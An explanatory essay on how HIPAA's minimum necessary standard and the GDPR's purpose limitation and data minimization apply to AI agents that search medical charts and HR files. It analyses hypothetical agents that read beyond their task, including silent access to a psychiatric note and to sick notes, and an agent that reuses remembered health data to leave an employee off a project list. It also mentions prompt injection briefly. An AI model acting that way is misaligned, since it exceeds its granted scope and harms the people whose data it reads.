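# Data minimization and purpose limitation for AI agents that search records

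## How agents search records, and what the two legal principles ask

Data minimization and purpose limitation are two principles of data-protection law. Purpose limitation prohibits an organization from collecting personal data for one stated purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Data minimization allows it to handle only as much personal data as the purpose requires. Both principles are older than AI agents, which use a language model to choose and run their own searches for a task. Hospitals and companies now connect such agents to patient charts, mailboxes and case files, and an agent may read dozens of records to produce a one-line answer.

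### From a question to an answer

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, describes a loop in which the model chooses its next action toward a goal, takes it, looks at the result, and repeats until the task is finished. When an agent works with records, most actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as a database query or a file search. Whatever a tool returns is added to the model's context, the text it works from, and the next call depends on everything there. To answer a question about a patient, an agent might list the documents in the chart, open two of them, find the name of an outside laboratory, and search for that name before writing an answer.

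Older software reads records more predictably than agents do. With a fixed database query, a programmer decides which fields the query returns, and a reviewer can inspect that decision before the query runs. In the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks the few passages that most resemble the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The designer fixes the number of passages in advance but doesn't know which ones the search will pick. An agent has no preset limit on what it reads or how much, unless somebody adds one.

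Designers accept this because it can produce better answers. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language model in four arrangements on 469 questions about 100 cancer patients and measured how often its answers agreed with oncologists' answers. Agreement was 71.5% with one-shot retrieval, 75.4% with several rounds of retrieval, and 75.8% when as much of the chart as would fit was loaded into the context. It reached 79.6% with an agent that had a search plan and explicit stopping conditions and ran new queries when the evidence fell short. The agent beat full-chart loading by 9.4 percentage points on questions that required synthesis across many documents, but by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, on questions that a single record could answer.

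### Three routes to one potassium value

An easy question such as "What was this patient's latest potassium value?" shows the privacy problem. Clinicians often ask it because too much or too little potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. *MedAgentBench* (2025), a standard test for medical agents, includes a task that begins with this question. An agent can find the answer in at least three ways.

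The narrowest search is a query for one laboratory result. Many hospital systems exchange data in FHIR, a format maintained by the standards body HL7. HL7's *Last N Observations Query* defines an operation for fetching a patient's most recent results. The agent specifies the patient, the laboratory code for serum potassium and a maximum of one result, and the server returns a single entry.

A keyword search of all the notes is wider. Searching for "potassium" returns passages that doctors and nurses wrote for other reasons, along with the surrounding text. A psychiatric note on an eating disorder may well come up, since repeated vomiting lowers potassium. The search may also miss the patient's potassium value if the doctor wrote it as "K 3.4".

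The widest route is to load two years of the chart and have the model look for the number. Two years is a realistic span. Scout, a chart-search agent at Duke University's health system, lets users choose how far back to search, and a two-year window replaced its all-time option in mid-2026, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The charts of the myeloma patients whom Moll and colleagues studied held a median of 55 documents, over a median follow-up of 6.3 years, and an average of about 1,650 laboratory values.

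Agents can often use several of these routes, and the model selects among them. *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test environment, provides separate requests for laboratory results and clinical notes. *AgentEHR* (2026) offers more than 19 tools, including time filters, keyword search and direct database queries.

### Four sets of data

Four terms help describe what happens on each route. Reachable data is everything the agent's credentials and tools would let it read, which may be one chart or every chart in the hospital. Read data is what the tools returned to the agent during the task. Needed data is the smallest set with which the agent can do the task correctly. Here, that set is the value, its unit, its date, and enough identifying information to confirm which patient it belongs to. Disclosed data is the personal data in the agent's answer, or in any message or order it sends.

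Suppose each route ends in the same answer, "3.4 mmol/L, Tuesday morning", and the agent holds the same credentials throughout. The reachable, needed and disclosed data are then the same for every route, but the data the agent reads ranges from one line to two years of someone's medical history.

Over-acquisition is reading personal data that the task did not need, whether or not the agent later discloses it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this problem, gives the example of an agent that needs one vital sign but also reads the patient's national ID number and home address, and of another that loads the full history of vital signs when the user asked for today's. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) uses the term "silent access" for cases where the surplus data leaves no trace in the final answer. Somebody who checks only answers could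 not tell the three potassium routes apart, so some tests, such as *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), now also measure the agent's path through the record.

Needed data is the hardest of the four sets to define. Zhang and colleagues include an item in a task's minimum scope only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, and they allow for several valid minimum paths. This makes sense because a discharge letter may quote the same potassium result as the laboratory table, and either would be enough.

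What the agent needs to see also depends on how the answer will be used. In the *MedAgentBench* task, the agent must order replacement potassium if the value falls below a threshold, and a careful clinician would check the patient's kidney function first. Even if the agent only has to look up the value, it may need the laboratory's comment on the sample, because damaged blood cells can make the potassium reading falsely high. People can reasonably disagree about whether the agent needs this extra information, but access to the psychiatric note is much harder to justify.

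### The two principles

In the United States, health records fall under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its minimum necessary standard. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations must take reasonable steps to limit their use, disclosure and requests of protected health information (identifiable health information that HIPAA covers) to the minimum needed for the intended purpose. The guidance calls for limiting unnecessary access as well as disclosure, so the standard applies even when a record is only read.

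The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (European Parliament and Council, 2016), or GDPR, covers every kind of personal data. Under purpose limitation, set out in Article 5, organizations must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them. Data minimization requires that the data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, in the wording of the UK version of the law quoted in *Data protection and privacy risks* by the ICO, Britain's regulator.

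Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, gives an example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). To find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could download the list, which would mean processing the data of everyone on it, or it could ask the organizer about that one name.

Both laws have their own exceptions and tests, and HIPAA's exception for treatment is broad. HIPAA also does not require a justification for every tool call. Lee and colleagues judge each call by whether the task needed it, but they describe this as a stricter rule that an institution may choose to impose on its agents.

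### Limits fixed in advance

Both principles start from the purpose. According to the ICO, an organization first defines what it is using the agent for, and can then establish what type and volume of information this requires. It should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

An agent searching records often cannot tell which one holds the answer until it has looked. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a system that extracts values from clinical documents. Filtering the documents by metadata (labels such as type or date) was not enough, because the labels were unreliable or missing. The system's agent therefore lists documents, inspects them and searches again until it has enough evidence.

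The potassium question can go wrong in the same way. If the hospital last tested potassium in March and a May result from an outside clinic exists only in a scanned letter, the narrow query returns the March value, and nothing in the reply shows that it is out of date.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three parts: working out what data a request in ordinary language requires, keeping unneeded data out of the model's context while it reasons, and giving the agent minimal privileges before anyone knows exactly what it will need.

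The AEPD doubts that these issues are unique to agents, at least as a matter of law. An office assistant who books a colleague's trip would use the same data as an agent doing the same job, and the regulator holds that the legal analysis should be the same. Minimization then depends on how the controller (the organization that decides why and how to process the data) designs the work and what instructions it gives. That seems right about who bears the duty, but there is still a practical difference. A clerk leafing through a paper chart also sees pages that turn out to be useless, but remembers little of them. An agent's tool copies those pages word for word into the context, where they usually stay until the task ends.

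Over-acquisition may be apparent only in hindsight. Suppose that an agent opens three letters and finds the potassium value in the third. By the definition above, reading the first two was over-acquisition, although opening them may have been sensible at the time. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by building a narrow path into each test case and checking that it suffices, but a real chart may not have such a path. Over-acquisition is therefore better treated as a measurement than as a finding of fault. HIPAA's "reasonable steps" standard seems to allow for a good-faith search that finds nothing, but it is less clear that it allows an agent to load two years of notes before trying the laboratory table.

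### Where a limit can sit

Lahjouji and Colaco observe that when language models only answered questions, an organization could enforce privacy in one place, by filtering the model's output. An agent also handles personal data in the queries it writes, the results it gets back, the arguments it passes to tools and the notes it saves to memory. The data it needs can change from one point to the next. In an example from the AEPD, an agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's spelling. It does need the name to send the email, but at that step it has no reason to analyze the text.

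| Place | A limit for the potassium question | What the limit reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent's account opens this patient's chart and no other | Reachable data |
| Search scope | For this task, searches cover only laboratory results from the past year | Reachable data |
| Tool output | The tool returns value, unit and date, without the address or the rest of the panel | Read data |
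| Context | Software removes each tool result once the agent has extracted the value | Time that read data stays in front of the model |
| Memory | Nothing about the patient carries over to the next task | Later reuse |
| Answer | A filter strips everything except the value and its date | Disclosed data |

Only restrictions on credentials, search scope and tool output can prevent an agent from taking in more data than its task requires, because they apply before the data reaches the model. Clearing the context, emptying the memory or filtering the answer limits the consequences after the model has received the data.

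An agent with a narrow search tool also needs narrow credentials, because its account may have access to every patient's chart even if its queries are narrow. HL7's *Example OperationDefinition/Observation-lastn (Narrative)*, which formally defines the latest-results operation, bars results that the user isn't authorized to see, but leaves each system to determine which users may see which patients' records.

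### Why over-acquisition matters without a leak

Extra reading can cause harm even if the answer contains only the potassium value. Zhang and colleagues describe surplus data as "one careless action or one attack away from an outright leak". The agent may copy it into a database entry or repeat it when the user asks a follow-up question. An attacker may extract it by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads. Reading less is only a partial defense against prompt injection, since an agent following an attacker's instructions can fetch any data it can still access. Surplus data can also lead to a wrong answer, because two years of a chart may hold dozens of potassium values and the model has to pick the right one.

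Reuse is a risk that develops more slowly. The AEPD considers a customer-service agent that stores past complaints in long-term memory to handle later ones better, and asks whether that memory needs to include the former customers' personal data. The ICO warns that agents may repurpose information that an organization collected for something else. So a psychiatric note that an agent read during a laboratory lookup, and then saved, could influence a referral letter months later. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, asks whether a procurement agent needs a supplier's entire litigation files when a risk score would do. Once the agent has the files, it can use them for purposes that nobody stated when they were collected.

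The remaining reason is that people have an interest in not being looked up without cause, whatever happens afterward. Kochar and colleagues ground privacy in personal autonomy, which they say includes freedom from the presence and persistence of AI agents as well as control over who receives which data. The ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people do not know that somebody is processing their information, and points out that they may then be unable to exercise their rights over it.

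This reason is easier to dispute than the risk of a leak. An employee who opens a neighbor's chart out of curiosity wrongs the neighbor even if the employee tells no one, but it is not obvious that software wrongs a patient in the same way by reading a page that no human sees and that the system deletes a minute later. Many patients might not mind. But they can hardly object or consent to a reading they cannot discover, and an answer that mentions only potassium does not show them what else the software read.

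## The HIPAA minimum necessary standard, applied to an agent that reads charts

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard has two parts. Section 164.502(b) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires covered entities (hospitals, insurers and other organizations under the rule) to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use, disclose and request to the minimum necessary. Section 164.514(d) lists the steps they must take to comply. Most of these steps are policies that a hospital writes in advance, which are hard to apply to software that decides what to open next while it works.

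### Whether reading by software is "use"

Section 160.103 defines use as the "sharing, employment, application, utilization, examination, or analysis" of identifiable health information within the organization that maintains it. The definition doesn't depend on who or what examines the information. An agent that loads a laboratory table to look for a potassium value is examining the table in the ordinary sense, and the hospital that deployed the agent is using the data.

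An agent that reads charts picks its next step from what it has just read, and it is hard to see how that would not count as "analysis". One could object that hospital computers have always processed charts, and that nobody treats a nightly backup as somebody looking at a record. But a backup copies text without drawing on its content.

The same section defines disclosure as releasing information, or giving access to it, outside the organization that holds it. So if the hospital runs the model on its own servers, reading a chart is only a use. If another company hosts the model, reading the chart is also a disclosure, because every tool result that enters the context leaves the hospital.

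HIPAA uses "request" more narrowly than programmers do. An agent makes a request when it queries another hospital through an exchange network, but not when it queries its own hospital's database.

### What the hospital must write down in advance

For internal uses, HHS tells hospitals in its guidance to identify in their policies which people or classes of people need access to do their jobs, which categories of information they need, and under what conditions. How a hospital prepares for disclosures and requests depends on how routine they are.

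| The agent's action | HIPAA's category | What the hospital needs beforehand | Review of the single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a chart in the hospital's own system | Use | Roles, categories of information, conditions of access | None |
| Sends the usual records with a common type of claim | Routine disclosure | A standard protocol that fixes the minimum for that type | None |
| Asks another hospital for records to settle an unusual billing dispute | Non-routine request | Criteria for working out the minimum | Every time |

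Section 164.514(d) bars a hospital from using, disclosing or requesting an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the hospital need not do this case by case. It can instead document in its policies that certain purposes require the entire record. One well-drafted policy paragraph could therefore cover every chart that an agent loads for those purposes.

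These provisions were written with people in mind. The policies must cover "persons or classes of persons" in the workforce, and an agent is neither. The sensible solution is to give the agent the role of whoever it is working for, so that it sees a billing clerk's categories of information when a billing clerk asks and a nurse's when a nurse asks. This fails if the agent runs on a single service account with access to every chart. If the policy lists only staff roles, that account has no role, and the agent can reach every chart in the hospital with no document to justify its access.

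### What the treatment exception covers

The exception to the standard that matters most for clinical agents covers "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment purposes", in HHS's wording. This exception omits uses, although others on the same list include them. For instance, a patient's signed authorization exempts both "uses or disclosures" from the standard. A doctor who reads the hospital's own chart to treat a patient is therefore still subject to the standard.

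A hospital needs a minimum necessary policy for a doctor who reads its own charts, but not for the same doctor's request to an outside clinic for treatment. The policy can be broad enough to make this difference small. HHS gives the example of policies that permit doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment "to have access to the entire medical record, as needed".

### An agent that helps a treating doctor

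Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's latest potassium value and the agent loads two years of the chart to find it. To meet the minimum necessary standard, the hospital needs a written policy that gives treating clinicians the entire record, explains why they need it, and covers software working at their request. A plausible justification is that a relevant finding may be anywhere in a chart. With that policy in place, nobody has to check whether the agent retrieved more than the question required, so loading two years of the chart is treated much the same as looking up the single lab result.

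HHS's example includes the words "as needed", so a lawyer could argue that no one needs two years of notes to report one number. I doubt that argument would be very persuasive on its own, because the same guidance rules out any duty to review each use.

The limit on which patients' charts the agent may open is firmer. A policy for treating clinicians covers only their own patients, so it does not cover an agent opening the wrong chart because it confused two people with the same surname.

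Suppose the newest result is from an outside clinic. When the agent requests it on the doctor's behalf, the treatment exception applies, and the clinic may send far more than one value. HHS confirms that a provider may disclose a complete record, including parts another provider created, for a permitted purpose such as treatment. Once those pages are in the hospital's own system, reading them is again a use, and the role policy governs it.

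### An agent that prepares a claim or an appeal

The minimum necessary standard applies to an agent that works on claims, because the exception for treatment does not cover billing. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a night of heart monitoring that a doctor ordered for a patient with low potassium, and the hospital's agent drafts the appeal. The agent reads the chart to find evidence and sends some of that evidence to the insurer, and HIPAA handles these two steps separately.

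To let billing staff read charts, the hospital needs a policy stating what they may see. The policy could allow access to the entire record, but the hospital would have to document why appeals require that much. Full access is easier to justify for a dispute over medical necessity, where the decisive sentence may be in a nursing note, than for an ordinary claim that needs a diagnosis and a procedure code.

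HIPAA prescribes standard formats for electronic claims, and HHS exempts the data elements that those formats require. An appeal letter with attachments has no such format, so the exemption doesn't cover it. A hospital that files the same kind of appeal every week can write a protocol that limits what it sends, for example to laboratory results, heart tracings and physician notes from the dates in dispute. For an unusual appeal, somebody must review the disclosure individually against the hospital's criteria.

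That review is the closest HIPAA comes to testing a single case, and it covers the information being disclosed. If the agent searched the chart for "potassium", read a psychiatric note about an eating disorder and left it out of the letter, the reviewer would approve the letter without learning that the agent had read the note. Such silent access can go undetected even under the strictest procedure in the rule.

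HHS allows a hospital to rely on the judgment of another covered entity, such as an insurer, about how much information that entity needs, provided the reliance is reasonable. The hospital can always make its own determination. An insurer's request for the full chart might therefore justify sending the full chart, but a request for three documents is weaker justification for an agent to open fifty to find them.

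### An agent that screens charts for research

A research agent might search for patients eligible for a trial of a new potassium drug. The purpose is research even when the person running the search also treats some of the patients. If a patient has signed an authorization that covers the screening, the minimum necessary standard does not apply, although the authorization limits what the researcher may use. Researchers usually haven't asked patients to sign one at this stage, because they use the screening to identify whom to ask.

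In that case the hospital normally needs a waiver of authorization from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that oversees research on people, or from a privacy board. The waiver must briefly describe the health information the board found necessary. HHS lets a hospital rely on this documentation to show that a researcher is requesting only the minimum necessary. HIPAA's requirements are lighter for work that prepares a study. The researcher must state that the review is necessary and that no health information will leave the hospital. A hospital whose agent sends text to an outside model would have to consider whether the second statement is true.

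Here too, nobody has to test each query, but the waiver sets a much more specific standard than "the entire record, as needed". If the board approved ages, diagnoses and potassium results, an agent that also loads clinical notes has gone beyond the approval, whatever the hospital's general policies allow. A screening agent may also read thousands of charts to find a few dozen candidates, while a doctor's agent reads one chart for a person who has come for care. Most of the people whose charts are screened will never hear about the trial.

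### Vendors as business associates

Most hospitals will buy an agent from a company or run it on a company's model. Under HIPAA, a company that handles protected health information on a hospital's behalf is a business associate and needs a contract with the hospital. This generally includes a company that hosts the model, even as a subcontractor to the agent's vendor. A vendor that only sells the software is not a business associate if the hospital runs the agent on its own machines and the vendor never has access to patient data.

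HHS states that the contract may not authorize the vendor to use or disclose information in a way that would violate the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it. Since 2013 the minimum necessary standard has also applied directly to business associates. A vendor that collects full charts because they might help improve its product can't simply cite the hospital's generous policy for doctors as justification, because that policy exists for treatment.

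Outside hosting also complicates the treatment exception. When a doctor's agent sends chart text to a hosted model, the purpose is treatment, but the recipient is a technology company, not a health care provider. Read literally, the exception does not cover that transfer, so the hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit it. The hospital could argue that the model needs whatever the doctor is entitled to see. That argument may well be enough, but the hospital should document it beforehand.

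HHS also lets a hospital rely on a professional at a business associate, such as a lawyer or an accountant, who states that the information requested is the minimum necessary. A tool call includes no such statement, and an agent is not a professional, so a hospital would be unwise to assume that each query requests only the minimum necessary.

### The amendments of November 2026

On January 21, 2021, HHS proposed changes to the Privacy Rule that were meant to remove barriers to coordinated care, according to its *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*. One change would exempt care coordination and case management for individual patients from the minimum necessary standard. Such work involves arranging services for a patient and following up on them. It often counts as treatment when a provider does it, but when an insurer does it, it generally falls under "health care operations", to which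 the standard applies. In its summary of an April 2026 meeting, NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS on health data, describes a related proposal to clarify that insurers' operations include this work for individuals as well as for whole populations.

HHS published the final rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's December 3 review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Covered entities then have 180 days to comply, with a longer transition for some contracts with business associates (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the compliance date as July 19, 2027.

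It is less clear whether HHS adopted the exemption. GAO's covering letter lists the "essential sharing" of health information for care coordination among the rule's aims, but does not settle the question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a law firm's forecast from July, listed an exception for disclosures involving health plans only as a possible provision. A hospital or insurer should check the amended section 164.502(b) before configuring an agent to rely on the exemption. Either way, the older text applies until January 19.

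Gayed reports a new provision, section 164.506(c)(6), that is separate from the exemption. It permits covered entities to disclose health information without the patient's authorization to social services agencies, community organizations and similar bodies, to coordinate an individual's care. The minimum necessary standard still limits what they can disclose to a housing agency, because the agency is not a health care provider and the treatment exception does not cover it. An exception limited to health plans would not cover it either. An agent that writes to the housing agency about a patient who keeps missing appointments should describe the housing problem and include the contact details, but leave out the laboratory history.

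If HHS adopted the exemption, agents could make its limits hard to enforce. The proposal distinguished work on an individual from work on a population. When people read the charts, the cost of a full review made it impractical to cover a population one person at a time. An insurer's agent could do this for 50,000 members and describe each review as individual care coordination.

### How much "reasonable efforts" requires of an agent

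The rule supports two different conclusions about an agent that reads broadly. One is that compliance depends on policies and roles, so a hospital with the right documents complies no matter how much the agent opens. The other is that an agent, unlike a doctor, can easily be held to a narrow scope for each task, which changes what counts as a reasonable effort.

The guidance better supports the argument from policies. HHS calls the requirements flexible, lets each organization fit them to its own practices, and does not require review of each use. For internal uses, section 164.514(d) requires the hospital to limit each role's access. Of the four sets of data, this limits what the agent could read. The protocols for disclosures and requests govern what moves between organizations. The rule and the guidance barely address what the agent actually reads within its access.

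The case for narrower limits starts from the general duty in section 164.502(b), which applies to the use itself. Section 164.514(d) makes role policies a condition of compliance, but it does not state that having them is always enough. HHS guidance also offers some support. HHS says hospitals do not have to rebuild their systems to comply, but it tells organizations to consider whether they can configure their records to open only certain fields. In its example, this may be unreasonable for a solo practitioner with paper files but reasonable for a hospital with electronic records. What is reasonable therefore depends partly on what the technology makes practical, and HHS last reviewed its main guidance in 2013, long before hospitals could restrict an agent's searches task by task.

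"At little cost" is the weak point in that argument. Restricting a potassium lookup to the laboratory table takes little engineering, but it can make the agent miss a newer result in a scanned letter, and that mistake can harm the patient. For an open question, such as why a patient is always tired, nobody can say in advance which part of the chart is irrelevant. But a hospital can't assume that reading more gives better answers. In the myeloma study, loading the full chart did worse than an agent's search. The study covered only one model and one kind of cancer, but it should make a hospital hesitate before writing "the agent needs the entire record" into a policy.

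For the treating doctor's agent, the argument from policies probably prevails today. A regulator would have trouble faulting a hospital for letting software read what the doctor could lawfully have read without it. Claims and research are different, because the hospital usually knows the task before the agent starts and often has a protocol or a waiver that lists the data. A hospital that has written down that an appeal needs three kinds of document from two days in March has little excuse for also giving the agent the other six years of records.

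## GDPR purpose limitation and data minimization, applied to an agent

HIPAA relies mostly on role policies that a hospital writes in advance. The GDPR applies its principles to everything an organization does with personal data, in any sector. Suppose a manager asks a company's HR agent how many days of annual leave an employee, Eva, has left. The agent queries the leave system, which returns eleven. It also opens Eva's absence folder and reads three sick notes, one of which mentions depression, before replying "eleven days".

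The company is the controller, no matter how freely the agent chose its steps. The ICO rejects the idea that an organization could blame the agent for errors. Ana Beduschi, a law professor whose study is summarized in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, also regards agents as tools, not controllers. She does see a difficulty, because in practice an agent may choose the methods and the order of tasks, which people normally expect the controller to do.

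### Opening a file is processing

Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including retrieval, consultation and use. Ireland's Data Protection Commission paraphrases this as "doing something with the personal data" in the glossary of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). In *Pankki S*, a case about logs, the EU's Court of Justice treated staff lookups in a customer's bank records as processing. So the company processed Eva's sick notes when the agent opened them, even though the answer contains only a number.

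The company therefore needs a purpose and a legal basis for opening the sick notes. Under the AEPD's comparison of agents with office staff, the company needs no new legal basis if the agent reads only what a clerk used to read, but it must justify any extra reading separately. The AEPD adds that using an agent is not a purpose in itself, so an employer can't justify opening the notes by saying that agents work better with more context.

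### Which purpose the agent is serving

Under Article 5(1)(b), the company must specify its purposes by the time it collects the data. It keeps leave records to administer leave, and it keeps sick notes to account for absences and pay sick pay. Putting both under "HR administration" so that the agent can read everything looks too vague. The ICO warns against purposes so broad that they cover every potential operation. In 2013 the EU regulators' joint working party gave the similarly general "marketing purposes" and "IT-security purposes" as examples that are usually too vague without more detail.

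Whether the agent used the sick notes for a second purpose depends on why it opened them. Under EU law, a worker who falls ill during annual leave may take those days later (*ANGED*, C-78/11). If nobody has credited Eva's days yet, the leave system is wrong, and the dates on a sick note would correct it. The agent would then be using data collected for sick pay to calculate leave, and the company would have to show that the two purposes are compatible. If the agent opened the notes only because they were in the next folder, the problem is minimization, because it read more than it needed for the first purpose.

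Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider when it reuses data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law that allows the reuse. The factors are the link between the original and new purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

The Court applied these factors in *Digi* (C-77/21), decided in October 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer data into a test database after a server fault and left it there until an ethical hacker accessed it more than a year later. The Court first asks whether the new purpose differs from the original one. If it does, the two must have a specific and logical link, close enough that customers could expect the new use. Testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose,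 because the faults threatened the service that customers had paid for. But Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required.

*Digi* is fairly permissive about reusing data but strict about keeping data that is no longer needed. Using the dates of Eva's illness to correct her leave would probably be allowed, since the two purposes are closely linked and she would expect the correction. Her diagnosis does not affect the number of days, so the correction does not need it.

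### What the leave question makes necessary

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. Recital 39, in the explanatory preamble, adds that a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve that purpose by other means.

The Court read the data minimization principle strictly in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had challenged Meta's use of data from Facebook and from other websites and apps to target advertising. The Court held that a social network may not target advertising by aggregating and analyzing all the personal data it obtains, without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It also repeated that a controller must not collect data that is not strictly necessary.

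The judgment concerned an advertising business that tracks people across the internet, and it does not settle how many files an agent may open. But its limits on time and type of data are easy to adapt to an agent that reads three notes. For Eva, they would restrict the agent to dates from the current leave year and exclude diagnoses and doctors' names. If the leave system is up to date, the agent needs nothing from the notes.

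The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) describes how CNIL, France's regulator, applied the necessity requirement to a pharmaceutical company's request to process the records of every active patient at the medical centers in a research project. CNIL refused because the scale was disproportionate. Most of the patients did not have prostate cancer, the disease being studied. An agent that opens every employee's absence folder to find those with leave to correct would have a similar problem.

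Article 9 also prohibits processing health data, including the sick notes, unless an exception applies. Even a note without a diagnosis is health data. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01), the Court treated a remark that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds as health data. One exception lets employers process what is necessary for their duties under employment law. It could cover the dates that correct Eva's leave, but it can't cover notes that the agent had no need to open, so the employer would breach the prohibition as well as the minimization principle.

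The employer may not expect this. The ICO notes that an agent can use or infer such data even when its goal doesn't involve any, and tells organizations to assess that possibility in advance. They then need either a valid exception or technical restrictions on the agent.

Like HIPAA's "reasonable steps", the word "reasonably" in recital 39 seems to leave some room for a sensible search that finds nothing. It is easy to defend an agent that opens a file called "leave corrections 2026" and finds it empty, but not one that opens every document with Eva's name on it, even if one of them contains a correction.

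### Design and proof

Article 25 requires the controller to build the principles into its systems, both when it chooses the means of processing and during the processing. The controller may take cost and the state of the art into account. By default, the system must process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and who can access the data.

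Eva's employer could therefore be at fault before any manager asks a question. If it connects the agent to the entire personnel drive and relies on the model to choose well, the agent can read unnecessary records by default. The AEPD wants controllers to define which services and repositories an agent can access for each processing activity, and to make sure that the restriction works. It calls this a "need to know" policy, and warns against agents that rely on "brute force" on data volume to be effective. It also wants controllers to restrict which tools an agent can invoke, how many times it can access data, and what arguments it passes. In the AEPD's view, an employer that sets none of these limits could violate minimization, accuracy and purpose limitation.

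For unstructured sources such as emails and meeting minutes, the AEPD recommends labeling documents and extracting the data a task needs before the agent uses them. A company could extract the dates from incoming sick notes once and never show the agent the notes. This is more work than giving the agent access to the folder, but it gives better answers if the notes are scanned or badly named.

Article 5(2) then requires the controller to demonstrate that it complied, so Eva doesn't have to prove that the agent read too much. The law firm Osborne Clarke, commenting on the AEPD's guide, concludes that a company will struggle to justify minimization or purpose limitation if it can't reconstruct where the data went. The answer, eleven days, doesn't help with that, because reading the notes was silent access.

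A successful test before launch is also weak evidence of what an agent will read later. The AEPD notes that small variations, such as a delayed reply from another system, can change the steps an agent takes, so the same question may lead it to read different records next week. The agency therefore wants controllers to automate their supervision at least as much as the processing. It also expects them to update their record of processing activities if the agent changes the categories of data or adds recipients. An outside company that hosts the model is often such a recipient, and the controller must tell employees about it.

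### If the agent remembers the sick notes

Suppose the agent saves what it read. Two months later, the manager asks it to suggest someone to lead a demanding project abroad, and the agent recalls the notes and leaves Eva off the list. The agent has now used the data for a second purpose, and the factors in Article 6(4) give a very different result for this use than for the leave correction.

| Factor | Dates of illness, used to correct Eva's leave | Remembered notes, used to choose a project leader |
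|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, because illness during leave changes the balance | Weak, because she supplied the notes to explain absences |
| Context | She would expect her employer to make the correction | She had to hand in the notes and depends on the employer for her career |
| Nature of the data | Health data, but dates are enough | Health data, including a diagnosis |
| Consequences | She may gain days of leave | She may lose an opportunity and never learn why |
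| Safeguards | The company can supply dates alone | Nobody separated the notes from other tasks |

The second use almost certainly fails. Even if the purpose were compatible, the Article 9 prohibition would still apply, and no duty under employment law requires a manager to use a diagnosis when choosing a project leader. The AEPD also reminds controllers that they must inform people before processing their data for a new purpose, which a manager can't do without knowing that the agent has kept the notes.

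The result is less obvious if the agent saves the notes only to answer the next question about Eva's leave. The purpose is the same, so the compatibility test doesn't apply. But Article 5(1)(e) lets the company keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires, and the original notes are still in the HR system. The agent's copy adds little and may be out of date. This is close to the fault in *Digi*, where a company kept a copy after finishing the job it was made for.

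The AEPD distinguishes memory that serves the whole organization from memory for one processing activity, one case or one user. The company's rule on illness during leave can go into the organization's memory, because every leave question depends on it. Eva's notes belong in the memory for her case, if the agent needs to save them at all. A later section covers the technical means of separating these memories.

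Deletion also becomes harder. If HR removes an old note from Eva's folder, the agent may still have a copy or a summary, such as "often absent in winter". The AEPD expects controllers to design agent memory so that people can exercise their rights of access, correction and erasure over it. Beduschi doubts that erasure will always work once the data has influenced how an agent makes decisions.

### What regulators have said about agents

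The AEPD followed its guide for organizations with advice to the public, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, which Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, says was published on October 27, 2026. The advice tells people to consider what an agent can see, remember and do in their name, where it sends data, and whether anyone else is affected. It recommends giving access to one folder or calendar instead of a complete account. If a service doesn't allow that, it tells users to consider whether the task justifies connecting it at all. It also warns that asking an agent to forget something is no substitute for using the service's deletion controls, and that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and deleting a connected app have different effects.

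One of its ten points is that a mailbox or contact list contains information about relatives, colleagues, clients and patients who never chose to deal with the agent, and the user's permission doesn't allow unrestricted use of those people's data. According to Hennis's summary of the part on work, employees should use only assistants that their organization has authorized and should not connect work email or documents to a personal AI account. If Eva's manager forwards her sick note to a personal AI assistant, the company remains responsible for the data.

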